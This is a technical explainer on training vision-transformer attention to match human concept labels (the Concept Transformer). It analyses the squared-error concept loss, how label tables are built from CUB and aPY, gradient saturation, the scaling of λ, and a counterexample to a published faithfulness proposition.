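# Supervising attention maps with human concept annotations: the squared-error concept loss and its trade-off with task loss

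## Attention, concepts and the labels people provide

Concept supervision of attention trains a neural network, usually an image classifier, with two kinds of human label. One kind gives the answer to the task, such as the species of a bird. The other names visible properties, called *concepts*, such as a black wing or a hooked bill. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the squared difference between the network's attention weights and a target table that researchers build from the concept labels. The aim is a classifier whose attention weights a bird expert could read as reasons for its answer. Researchers then need to check how the penalty affects accuracy on the main task, and whether weights that match the labels reflect how the network reaches its answer.

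*Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known system of this kind. It builds on attention, which researchers had argued about for years.

### Attention weights and the dispute over them

An attention mechanism computes weighted averages. The network represents each piece of its input as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to produce *queries*, *keys* and *values*. A query belongs to the place that gathers information, and a key to a place that information might come from. The network scores each pair of query and key by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive attention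 weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network uses these weights to average the values, which carry the content.

A transformer network stacks many layers of this operation. For text, the pieces of input are words or fragments of words. A vision transformer cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches and treats them as a sequence (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide yields 196 patches. The network adds one artificial element, the classification token, whose vector serves as a summary of the whole image.

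People wanted to read attention weights as explanations because the weights are already available, sum to 1, and are easy to draw over a sentence or photograph as a heat map. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading, mostly on text classifiers built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains an output, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce different outputs. They found that the correlations were weak and inconsistent, and they could often find very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. For one film review, the network put heavy weight on the word "waste" and predicted a negative verdict. When Jain and Wallace shifted the weight to "was", the prediction stayed the same.

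Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative attention weights Jain and Wallace produced, by random shuffling or by an automated search run separately for each text, were disconnected from the network that normally computes them. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one. They did manage to train complete networks that imitated the original predictions with different attention, so part of the original concern still held. But these networks' weights worked poorly in a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, that model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.70 with the alternative weights, 0.91 with the ordinary ones and 0.86 with equal weights on every word.

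*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the debate over attention as explanation concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, so the results do not automatically carry over to transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, claim that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are mistaken. Their case for attention relies on a processed attention matrix that keeps only the effective components, so it supports a weaker claim than that the raw weights explain the output.

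Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention explains anything depends on which of two properties one wants. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it agrees with the reasons they would give. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. An explanation can have either without the other. Training attention on human labels directly targets plausibility, because it pushes the weights towards what people marked. It doesn't necessarily improve faithfulness, because a network could produce exactly the labelled map and still base its answer on some other feature of the input. Jain and Wallace themselves named one version of such training as promising, in which researchers tie attention to human *rationales*, the words that a person marks as the reason for a label.

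### Supervised attention before the Concept Transformer

Supervised attention predates this dispute. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) supervised a network that writes a caption one word at a time and, for each word, spreads its attention over a 14 by 14 grid of image locations. They used the Flickr30k Entities dataset, in which annotators had drawn boxes around the things that caption phrases refer to. They turned each box into a target map with 1 inside and 0 outside, shrank it to the grid and rescaled it to sum to 1. To the captioning loss they added the cross-entropy between target and attention, weighted by a coefficient λ. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, so it suits maps that each sum to 1. Words with no region of their own, such as "a" and "is", added nothing to the penalty.

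Liu and colleagues measured success as the share of attention that fell inside the correct box. When the network was made to reproduce the human captions, supervision raised that share from 38% to 43% on the test images; attention spread evenly over the picture would have scored 32%. Caption quality also rose slightly. A variant with less direct annotations shows how much the method depends on the attention target. It had only object outlines with category names, which Liu and colleagues matched to caption words by the similarity of their word vectors. This paired "kitchen" with "spoon", so they had to give every scene word an even target across the whole image.

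The squared-error form of the penalty, which the Concept Transformer adopted, comes from a different source that used no human annotation. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, started from the observation that trained language models often settle into simple attention patterns, such as looking at the next word, the previous word or the first word of the text. They supplied those patterns as targets from the beginning of training and penalised the squared difference between each guided attention matrix and its pattern. (They write H for the attention matrix and P for the target, which can confuse readers used to the Concept Transformer's notation.) They also reduced the weight of the penalty linearly to zero during training.

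Their aim was to speed up training. After a day, the language-modelling loss of their 16-layer model had dropped from 11 to 2.5, while the same model without guidance was at 6.5. They also reported models that did well at language modelling even though none of their attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) tracked which words refer to the same thing. Good task performance is therefore no evidence that attention is meaningful. This matters for any work that uses the same loss, because a squared-error penalty pulls attention towards whatever table one supplies, whether or not the table means anything.

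### The Concept Transformer head

Rigotti and colleagues cite that work as a precedent and replace its fixed patterns with human concept labels. Their Concept Transformer is a classifier *head*, the last part of a network, which turns internal features into a score for each class. It can replace the head of an ordinary image classifier, and the whole network is then trained together.

Attention in this head runs from patches to concepts. Each patch vector becomes a query. Each concept has a learned vector of its own, from which the head computes a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K, and d as their length, the attention map is

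$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the softmax runs over the concepts, separately for each patch. A therefore has one row per patch and one column per concept, and every row sums to 1. This differs from the captioning network, where the weights for one word summed to 1 over the *locations* in the image. Here a patch has a fixed budget of attention to divide among the concepts, and a patch of empty sky has to spend its budget on bird concepts like any other.

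The rest of the head is deliberately simple. For each patch, it averages the concepts' value vectors, weighted by that patch's row of A. It then converts the result into class scores with one more matrix and averages the scores over all patches. Each concept therefore adds to a class score its average attention weight times a number that is fixed after training. Rigotti and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on this additive structure and give a short proof.

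Nothing in the architecture gives a concept its name. In the code that Rigotti and colleagues published, the concept vectors start out as random numbers, and the column that is supposed to stand for "black wing" is at first just a column. The name comes from the target map H, a table of the same shape as A that encodes which labelled concepts are present at which patches. The total loss is

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda \lVert A - H \rVert_F^2$$

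Here L_cls is the task loss, which is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is the concept loss, which Rigotti and colleagues call the explanation loss. It is the sum of the squared entries of A − H. If a patch's attention weights for three concepts are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the targets are 1, 0 and 0, that patch contributes 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. The coefficient λ is zero or positive and sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the columns of A keep whatever roles they acquire from training on the classification task.

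For *spatial* concepts, which have a place in the image, the head works on patches, as above. For *global* concepts, which describe the whole object, it works on a single vector that summarises the image, so A and H shrink to one row each. When a dataset has both, Rigotti and colleagues run two heads side by side and combine their class scores. Their paper describes averaging the two sets of scores and using the classification token as the summary, whereas their code adds the scores and computes the summary as a learned weighted average of the patch vectors. The code also averages A over several parallel attention heads before returning it.

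Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, keep the same squared-error loss but compute the concept vectors from each input instead of learning one fixed set. They also penalise the entropy of the attention map, which favours concentrated weights and needs no labels.

### The datasets and what their labels contain

Rigotti and colleagues evaluated the Concept Transformer on three image datasets, whose concept labels differ in ways that affect every later result.

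| Dataset | Task | Concepts used | Concept labels describe | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species, 11,788 images | 108 of 312 | the image, after a filter by species | for spatial concepts, through body-part points |
| aPY | 32 object classes, 14,350 objects | 64 | the individual object | none |
| MNIST even/odd | even or odd digit | 10 | the individual image | none |

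CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has the richest annotations of the three. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) lists 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, each with a code for the annotator's certainty, along with 15 points that mark body parts, each with a visibility flag, and one box around the bird. The attributes have no positions, so a researcher who wants to locate "black wing" in the image has to combine the attribute with the point for the wing. A point marks one spot rather than the outline of the part, so any spatial target map for CUB can show only roughly where the part is.

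The attribute labels are originally judgements about single photographs, which Rigotti and colleagues then filter by species. For each species, they keep only the concepts present in at least 45% of its images. They then drop any concept that meets this threshold in fewer than 9 species, which leaves 108 concepts. The filter removes stray labels, but it also removes correct ones. For example, if only a third of a species' photographs show a grey belly, the filter removes the "grey belly" label from all of them.

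*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a common version of CUB with 112 attributes, in which all images of a species share the same concept labels. A photograph can then have the label "black wing" even if the wing is out of sight, and a network can predict every concept correctly just by recognising the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares these shared labels with labels made for each image, using models that predict concepts first and the class from them. With shared labels, the patches that most strongly activated a concept often lay on the bird's head, even for concepts unrelated to the head, whereas with per-image labels they lay closer to the right part. This evidence consists of pictures for a handful of concepts, and the models are not Concept Transformers, but the same incentive to rely on the species exists wherever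 the species determines the concept labels.

The aPY dataset (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo) contains 15,339 everyday objects, such as animals, vehicles and furniture. Rigotti and colleagues dropped the 989 objects that had no attributes, leaving 14,350, and cropped each one out of its photograph. There are 64 attributes, such as "tail", "door" and "furry", and each object has between 2 and 43 of them, with an average of about 20. Many attributes name parts, but the labels apply to the whole object, so every concept in aPY is global. The labels are also incomplete. Rigotti and colleagues show a car whose annotation lacks "wheel" and "door", though both are visible. The concept loss penalizes correct attention to concepts that are missing from the annotation in this way.

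MNIST even/odd is closer to a demonstration. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit, shown in a 28 by 28 pixel image, is even or odd. The ten concepts are the digits themselves, which the original dataset already labels, so no one had to annotate anything new. The digit fully determines the answer, whereas in CUB and aPY many concepts together suggest a class and no single concept determines it.

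*ASCENT-ViT* (2025) reuses the processed aPY and adds other datasets, including 10,000 kidney images with the concepts kidney, tumour and cyst, and Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects in images, produced the annotations for ten of those attributes, so for them the attention target is another network's output rather than a person's judgement.

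## How the squared-error loss shapes attention

The concept loss requires H to have a number for every pair of patch and concept, but human labels are less complete. For example, an annotator marks a point on a bird's forehead and records that the forehead is yellow. Someone has to choose values for the many cells that the annotator never considered, and those choices determine which attention maps give a low loss.

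### From a labelled bird part to a row of H

For CUB, Hong and colleagues sorted the 108 concepts by hand into 95 spatial concepts, such as a yellow forehead or a black eye, and 13 global ones, such as a perching-like shape or a black primary colour. Because the spatial and global heads are separate, each photograph needs two target tables. For a photograph split into 196 patches, the spatial table has 196 rows and 95 columns, and the global table has one row and 13 columns.

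Suppose the point for the forehead lies 130 pixels from the left edge of a 224-pixel image and 50 pixels from the top. With patches 16 pixels wide, it falls in the ninth column and fourth row of the 14 by 14 grid, which is patch 51 counting along the rows. If the filtered labels for this photograph include "yellow forehead", the researcher writes a 1 where row 51 meets the column for that concept. With an outline of the part instead of a point, the researcher could write a 1 for every patch the outline covers, so a wing that spans twelve patches would have a 1 in twelve rows. Attention in one of these rows doesn't reduce attention in the others, because the softmax divides attention among the concepts within each patch.

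Some patches get several labels, because the forehead, eye and bill of a small bird can share one patch, and a bill has both a shape and a colour. Rigotti and colleagues call H the "desired distribution of attention", which suggests that each row sums to 1, with 0.5 for each of two labelled concepts. Their formula works equally well with a 1 for each, and the code listing in their paper covers the head but not the loss, so it doesn't show which values they used.

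Most patches get no label. CUB marks at most 15 points per bird, so if only the patch under each point receives labels, at least 181 of the 196 rows are empty. A researcher can keep those rows in the loss as zeros, or drop them, as Liu and colleagues did for caption words with no matching region. Another option is to add a concept meaning "none of these", with a target of 1 on every empty patch, so that attention from a patch of sky can go to that concept. However, the extra concept would have a value vector too, so the classifier could use the amount of background as evidence for a species unless the researcher fixes that vector at zero.

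Missing labels are harder to handle, because a zero in H can mean that the annotator checked and found the concept absent, that the part was out of sight, or that nobody recorded it. The loss treats all of these alike. If a car has four visible concepts but the annotation lists only three, the target might give each listed concept 1/3. Attention of 1/4 on each visible concept, arguably the ideal answer, then has a loss of 3 × (1/3 − 1/4)² + (1/4)² = 1/12. Deleting the missing concept's column from the sum doesn't fully solve this, because attention on that concept still leaves less for the other three, and the loss still penalizes them for falling below 1/3. One would have to rescale the attention over the known concepts before comparing it with the target.

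### What a row of attention can reach

Each row of A sums to 1, so the loss has a minimum above zero whenever a row of raw labels has a different sum, as it usually does. To find this minimum, let a be one patch's row of attention over C concepts and h be its target row, with k ones and zeros elsewhere.

If k is at least 1, any weight on an unlabelled concept is wasteful. Moving it to a labelled concept reduces the error on both. So the best attention lies entirely on the k labelled concepts. Their shortfalls, 1 − a_c, add up to k − 1 however the attention is split, and a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when its terms are equal. The best attention is therefore 1/k on each labelled concept, and the remaining error is

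$$k\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{(k-1)^2}{k}.$$

If the row is all zeros, the error is the sum of the squared attention weights. This sum is smallest when attention is uniform, where it equals C × (1/C)² = 1/C. A softmax reaches this minimum exactly when all the scores are equal. But it never outputs an exact zero, so for a row with at least one label but fewer than C, the network can only approach the minimum.

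With the three concepts "yellow forehead", "black eye" and "hooked bill", the possible cases are as follows, up to a change of order.

| Labels on the patch | Raw target | Best attention | Error left | Rescaled target | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forehead | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| forehead, eye | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | (½, ½, 0) | 0 |
| all three | (1, 1, 1) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 4/3 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 |
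| none | (0, 0, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ⅓ | cannot be rescaled | – |

Dividing each labelled row by its sum removes the leftover error and keeps the same best attention, but it also changes the size of the gradient. Suppose a patch has five labels and attention places half its weight on them, evenly spread. For each unit of attention shifted onto the labelled concepts, the error falls about nine times as fast with raw labels as with rescaled ones. With raw labels, the gradient also stays close to its full size as attention approaches its best value, so patches with many labels dominate the loss. This issue doesn't arise in MNIST even/odd, because each image has exactly one digit and its row already sums to 1.

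An empty row, with zeros in every cell, trains the network in exactly the same way as a row with 1/C in every cell. This is because the attention weights always sum to 1, so adding the same number to every entry of h changes the loss only by a constant. Leaving the 181 empty patches of a CUB photograph in the loss therefore trains the network to spread each patch's attention evenly over 95 concepts.

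This matters because the head averages attention over all patches before it scores the classes. Suppose the network fits such a target perfectly and a concept is the only label on one patch. Its average attention over the image is 1/196 from that patch plus 181/(196 × 95) from the empty ones, or about 0.0148. An absent concept gets about 0.0097 from the empty patches alone, so the present concept gets only about 1.5 times as much attention as an absent one, even with a perfect fit. Dropping the empty rows avoids this, but the task loss then determines what those 181 patches attend to.

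The concept errors that Rigotti and colleagues report for aPY fit rescaled labels with squared errors summed over concepts, so that is probably what they computed. The reported values, which they label mean squared errors, lie between about 0.06 and 0.25 depending on λ. An average object has about 20 of the 64 attributes. With raw labels, the error would be at least 19²/20 ≈ 18 if summed over concepts, or 0.28 if averaged, and every reported value is below that. With rescaled labels and an average over concepts, the error could not exceed about 0.02, which is lower than every reported value.

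On this reading, uniform attention over all 64 concepts would give an error of 1/20 − 1/64 ≈ 0.034 for an object with 20 attributes and 0.48 for an object with only 2. The average over the dataset depends on how many objects have few attributes, but an error of 0.06 may be little better than that of uniform attention, and part of the fall from 0.25 could come from attention spreading out. A low concept loss needs to be compared with the uniform map's loss before it is taken as evidence that a network has learned the concepts.

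### From the error to the scores

Training doesn't adjust attention weights directly. It adjusts the scores that go into the softmax, and the shape of the softmax decides how much of the error gets through. Write s_c for the score of concept c on one patch. Raising s_c raises a_c and lowers all the other weights:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_c} = \begin{cases} a_c(1-a_c) & \text{if } j=c\\ -a_j a_c & \text{if } j\neq c.\end{cases}$$

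The error on the patch is the sum of (a_j − h_j)² over the concepts j, and its derivative with respect to a_j is 2(a_j − h_j). Multiplying each of these by the softmax derivative and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_c}\sum_j (a_j-h_j)^2 = 2a_c\Big[(a_c-h_c)-\sum_j a_j(a_j-h_j)\Big].$$

The bracket compares the error on concept c with the attention-weighted average error on the patch. Because a_c multiplies the bracket, a concept with almost no attention has a gradient of almost zero, even when the target gives it all the attention.

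Suppose a patch has attention (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and target (0, 1, 0), so almost all the attention is on the wrong concept. The weighted average error is 0.98 × 0.98 − 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.951. For the right concept, the gradient is 2 × 0.01 × (−0.99 − 0.951) ≈ −0.039. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it correctly raises this concept's score, but the step is tiny. The third concept, which is also wrong, has a gradient of about −0.019, so its score rises too, at about half the rate. This happens because moving attention from the first concept to either of the others lowers the loss.

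Under cross-entropy with a target that sums to 1, the gradient is simply a_c − h_c. The right concept gets −0.99, and the third gets +0.01, which lowers its score. The comparison for the right concept in several situations is:

| Situation | Attention on the right concept | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 concepts | 0.333 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| Confidently wrong, 3 concepts | 0.01 | −0.039 | −0.99 |
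| More confidently wrong, 3 concepts | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.999 |
| Uniform, 95 concepts | 0.0105 | −0.021 | −0.99 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to CUB. With 95 concepts, uniform attention is small on every concept, so a network can receive a weak signal without being confidently wrong. Randomly initialised concept vectors will often start out with fairly uniform attention. When attention is uniform, the squared error gives the right concept's score about 1/48 of the gradient it would get from cross-entropy.

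The score is the product of a query and a key, divided by √d. So the signal continues from the scores into the patch's query and the concepts' keys, and from there into the concept vectors and the image network underneath. The value matrix and the final output matrix receive no direct gradient from the concept loss. It shapes where attention goes, and leaves the task loss to decide what attention to a concept implies about the class. (The values can still shift indirectly, because each concept's key and value come from the same vector.)

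A small gradient can do more than delay the correction of the attention. Hong and colleagues train with AdamW, which scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients and so compensates when all the gradients are small. But each parameter's gradient is a sum of contributions from many patches and from the task loss, and AdamW scales only the sum. The tiny contribution of a confidently wrong patch therefore stays small relative to the rest.

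The task loss is subject to the same factor. Let u_c be the rate at which the task loss changes with the image's average attention to concept c, and let P be the number of patches. The task gradient on the score is then

$$\frac{a_c}{P}\Big[u_c-\sum_j a_j u_j\Big].$$

The task loss's gradient with respect to a concept's attention score shrinks with a_c, just as the concept loss's gradient does. So when attention to a concept is close to zero, the squared-error loss doesn't weaken relative to the task loss at that score. Both have little effect on the score, and the attention stays roughly where it is. Cross-entropy's gradient would not shrink in this way, so it would keep pushing the attention towards the label whatever the task loss favours. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy at the same λ would therefore change the balance between the two objectives as well as the speed of learning.

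### Other losses for the same target

Unlike squared error, cross-entropy doesn't require masking empty rows. It multiplies the logarithm of each attention weight by the corresponding target, so a row of zeros contributes nothing. For a rescaled row with k equal labels, its minimum is log k instead of zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of mismatch between distributions, subtracts that constant, so it reaches zero at a perfect match and has the same gradient.

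Squared error has an advantage when labels are unreliable. Its value for a one-label patch can't exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as attention to the labelled concept approaches zero. Suppose the species labels assign "black wing" to a photograph whose wing is hidden, and the network confidently attends to what is visible. Squared error then produces a gradient of perhaps −0.039, compared with −0.99 for cross-entropy. The small gradient slows the correction of real mistakes, but it also protects correct attention from false labels. Which effect matters more depends on how often the label is wrong when it conflicts with confident attention, which could be fairly often for CUB and aPY.

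Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) avoided the fixed budget in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*. They trained text classifiers on words that people had highlighted, and met the same mismatch between yes-or-no labels and weights that sum to 1. Supervising the softmax weights directly did not work for them, so they instead applied a sigmoid function to each pre-softmax score. A sigmoid maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so several words can be close to 1 at once. The classifier still used the softmax weights to make its prediction.

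They then measured the overlap between the sigmoid outputs β and the labels h with the Jaccard index, which divides the shared part by the combined total:

$$J = \frac{\sum_c \beta_c h_c}{\sum_c \beta_c+\sum_c h_c-\sum_c \beta_c h_c}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give this overlap, J, as the loss, but J equals 1 at a perfect match, so training has to minimise 1 − J. They chose the overlap because people highlight only a few words, and an ordinary loss would put too much emphasis on the unmarked ones. Concept maps for CUB have the same imbalance, with at most a few dozen of the 18,620 cells set to 1.

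For the three bird concepts, sigmoid outputs of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) on a patch labelled (1, 1, 0) give an overlap of 1.7/2.1 ≈ 0.81. Both labelled concepts can score high because raising one sigmoid output doesn't lower the other. Passing the same underlying scores through a softmax gives attention of about (0.69, 0.31, 0.01), so the two concepts that are nearly equal in the loss differ by a factor of more than two in the weights the classifier uses. An overlap loss thus fits yes-or-no labels better, but it supervises a quantity that isn't quite the attention map people will see. Nguyen and colleagues kept the softmax weights and used the KL divergence for softer targets that already sum to 1, which they generated with rules based on word classes.

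*ASCENT-ViT* prints a version that looks like a detail of notation. Its formula contains the Frobenius norm without the square, that is, the square root of the summed squared errors. The gradients with respect to the attention map are

$$\nabla_A\lVert A-H\rVert_F^2 = 2(A-H),\qquad \nabla_A\lVert A-H\rVert_F=\frac{A-H}{\lVert A-H\rVert_F}.$$

The gradient of the squared loss shrinks as attention approaches the target. The gradient of the unsquared loss has a constant norm of 1 until the match is exact, where it is undefined. The unsquared loss behaves like a squared loss whose coefficient, λ/(2‖A − H‖_F), grows as the error shrinks. If the summed squared error is 100, ‖A − H‖_F is 10 and the unsquared loss has a gradient 1/20 the size of the squared loss's. The two gradients are equal when the summed squared error is 0.25, and below that the unsquared loss has the larger one. With the unsquared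 loss, the concept term therefore gains weight against the task loss as the fit improves.

Dividing by the norm of the whole table also means that a large error on one patch shrinks the gradient on every other patch. Taking the root doesn't fix saturation, because the gradient still passes through the softmax and is multiplied by a_c. The missing square may only be a typo, since *ASCENT-ViT* also reports concept errors on aPY as mean squared error. But implementing the formula as printed will give a different trade-off from the squared loss at the same λ.

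### Sums, means and the real size of λ

The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared error over all cells, while software libraries usually average it by default. The difference is easy to miss because both versions have the same minimum when the concept loss is used alone, but it matters once a task loss is added. For 196 patches and 95 concepts, the table has 18,620 cells, so λ = 1 with a mean is equivalent to λ ≈ 0.00005 with a sum. Summing over concepts and averaging over patches gives an intermediate value, 1/196 of the full sum.

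The same λ can make the concept labels overwhelm the task loss or barely matter, depending on whether the concept loss is a full sum or a full mean. The gradients above show this for a patch with one label and uniform attention over 95 concepts. In this example, λ = 1 and the task loss responds to attention on the labeled concept with a strength of 1 (the bracket in the task gradient). With a full sum, the concept loss's gradient on that concept's score is about 390 times as large as the task loss's, partly because the task loss reaches each patch only through an average over 196 patches. With a full mean, the task loss's gradient is about 48 times as large as the concept loss's.

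The size of the factor also varies between datasets and between heads. It is 64 for aPY, which has one row per object, and 10 for MNIST even/odd. In CUB, a full mean would divide the spatial head's loss by 18,620 and the global head's by 13, shifting the balance between them by a factor of more than 1,400 compared with summing. With masking, one can average over all 196 patches or only the 15 or so that carry labels. If the code sums over the images in a batch instead of averaging, the loss also scales with the batch size. Values of λ from different papers are comparable only if all these conventions match.

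The same problem affects any additional penalty. On CUB, Hong and colleagues used λ = 1.0 and an attention-sparsity weight of 0.5 for both the Concept Transformer and their own model. The sparsity term, an entropy penalty, favours concentrated attention, which conflicts with a rescaled target that spreads attention evenly over several labels.

The balance between the squared error and the entropy penalty depends on how each is scaled. Suppose both are sums over the concepts of a patch, with natural logarithms in the entropy. Spreading attention evenly over m of the k labelled concepts then gives a loss of (1/m − 1/k) + 0.5 ln m. For k = 5, matching the target exactly gives a loss of 0.80, while putting half the attention on each of two labelled concepts gives 0.65. Two concepts give the lowest loss for every k ≥ 2, so when k is greater than 2 the network would lower its loss by ignoring correct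 labels. If the code instead averages the entropy over the 95 concepts but sums the squared error, the penalty is 95 times weaker, and spreading attention evenly over all k labelled concepts gives the lowest loss.

### Several heads, one target

Rigotti and colleagues' code returns the average of the parallel attention heads, so a loss on the returned map constrains only that average.

How much the heads can differ from one another depends on the row. If the target is (1, 0, 0), the mean can match it only when every head gives all its attention to the first concept, because no head can have a weight above 1 to make up for another. If the target is (½, ½, 0), one head can attend only to the forehead and another only to the eye, or both can split their attention evenly, and the loss is the same. For an empty row left in the loss, the ideal mean is uniform, and heads can reach it while each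 concentrates on different concepts for reasons unrelated to the labels.

In training, the mean map never matches the labels perfectly, so individual heads have more room to deviate from them. With two heads, as in *ASCENT-ViT*, a mean weight of 0.1 on an unlabelled concept can come from a weight of 0.2 in one head and 0 in the other. With M heads, a single head can have up to M times the mean weight. A researcher who wants every head to follow the labels can apply the loss to each head's map before averaging. This would also train all the heads toward the same map, which removes much of the reason for having several.

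## What can be proved about explanations from supervised attention

The Concept Transformer turns attention into class scores by a rule simple enough that some of its properties can be proved for every input. Only half of what Rigotti and colleagues claim to prove follows from this rule, and that half holds with or without concept labels.

### Class scores as sums over concepts

With a single attention head, the score of class i for an image x with P patches is

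$$z_i(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}[AVO]_{pi}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\gamma_c(x)\,(\beta_c)_i,\qquad \gamma_c(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_{pc},\qquad (\beta_c)_i=[VO]_{ci}.$$

Here V stacks the concepts' value vectors, and O is the matrix that converts them into class scores. Only A differs between patches, so averaging the scores over patches is the same as averaging the attention, which gives γ_c. The list β_c has one number per class and is fixed after training.

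A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only differences between scores affect the result, so for any two classes i and j

$$\log\frac{\Pr(i\mid x)}{\Pr(j\mid x)}=\sum_c\gamma_c(x)\big[(\beta_c)_i-(\beta_c)_j\big].$$

Suppose "black wing" has average attention 0.1, and its numbers for Scarlet Tanager and Summer Tanager are 12 and 2. Unlike most neural networks, this model lets us calculate the concept's contribution exactly. It adds 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1 to the log-odds in favour of Scarlet Tanager over Summer Tanager.

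The equation fits a general scheme from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Models in this scheme multiply each concept's activation by a coefficient and add up the products. The coefficients may change with the input, but only slowly. In the Concept Transformer, the γ's are the activations and the β's are constant coefficients, so this stability condition holds automatically. The scheme also requires that people can interpret each activation. The additive equation does not help meet this requirement, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat as a matter for each application.

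### Proposition 1 and its proof

Rigotti and colleagues define a concept's preferred output, i_c, as the class with the largest number in β_c, and assume that there is only one such class. Their Proposition 1 has two parts:

- Setting γ_c to zero from outside lowers the probability of class i_c.
- The correlation between γ_c(x) and the probability of class i_c is strictly positive.

For the first part, write r_i for the total that all the other concepts contribute to class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of γ_c(β_c)_{i_c} gives

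$$\Pr(i_c\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_{i_c}}}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(r_i-\gamma_c[(\beta_c)_{i_c}-(\beta_c)_i]\big)}.$$

The square bracket is zero for class i_c and positive for every other class, because i_c has the largest number. Setting γ_c to zero removes the positive amount subtracted from the exponent of every other class. Their terms in the denominator grow while the numerator stays the same, so the probability of i_c falls. By the same reasoning, increasing γ_c raises the probability of i_c as long as every r_i stays fixed.

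This settles the first part, but only for the class that the concept favours most, which may not be the class the model predicts. Removing a concept can raise or lower the probability of any other class.

### Why the correlation does not follow

Rigotti and colleagues infer the second part from the last step of that proof. But that step holds the other concepts' attention fixed, which isn't possible on real inputs because every row of A sums to 1. The γ's therefore also sum to 1, so any attention one concept gains must come from others.

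Two concepts are enough for a counterexample. Let β_a = (1, 0) and β_b = (5, 0), so both concepts favour the first class. Since γ_b = 1 − γ_a, the first class has a score of γ_a + 5(1 − γ_a) = 5 − 4γ_a, and the second class always has a score of 0.

| Attention to a | Attention to b | Score of class 1 | Probability of class 1 | Probability after setting γ_a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
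| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.924 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.858 | 0.731 |

Within each row, removing concept a lowers the probability of class 1, as the first part of the proposition requires. Going down the rows, attention to a rises while the probability of class 1, the class a favours, falls, so the two are negatively correlated on any set of images where γ_a varies.

This situation is probably common. MNIST even/odd has ten concepts and two classes, so at least five concepts must share a preferred class. If "7" favours "odd" less strongly than "9" does, shifting attention from "9" to "7" makes "odd" less likely. Using independent weights for each concept, such as sigmoid outputs, would not fully fix the problem. A weak concept could still tend to appear in images that lack a strong one, which could make its correlation with their shared class negative.

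Rigotti and colleagues also say that the second part satisfies Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition of faithfulness, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure something different. They remove each feature in turn, record the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlate the drops with the features' relevance scores. In the last row of the table, removing concept a lowers the probability by 0.127 and removing concept b lowers it by 0.168, although a has four times as much attention. With attention as the relevance score, the correlation across these two concepts is −1. The products γ_c(β_c)_1 are 0.8 for a and 1.0 for b, so they rank the concepts correctly, but an attention heat map shows only the first factor of each product.

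Another problem is that setting γ_a to zero in the last row leaves total attention of 0.2, which no image can produce. A second head with β_a = (−4, 0), β_b = (0, 0) and a constant 5 added to the score of class 1 gives that class a score of 5 − 4γ_a, so it agrees with the first head on every possible image. But in the second head the preferred class of a is class 2, and removing a raises the probability of class 1 from 0.858 to 0.993. The first part of Proposition 1 holds for both heads, but it is less informative about the concept than it seems, because a concept's preferred class can depend on which of several equivalent sets of parameters training happens to find. Rescaling the remaining attention to sum to 1 after the removal avoids this ambiguity, and both heads then give 0.993. With rescaling, however, the first part of the proposition fails for the first head.

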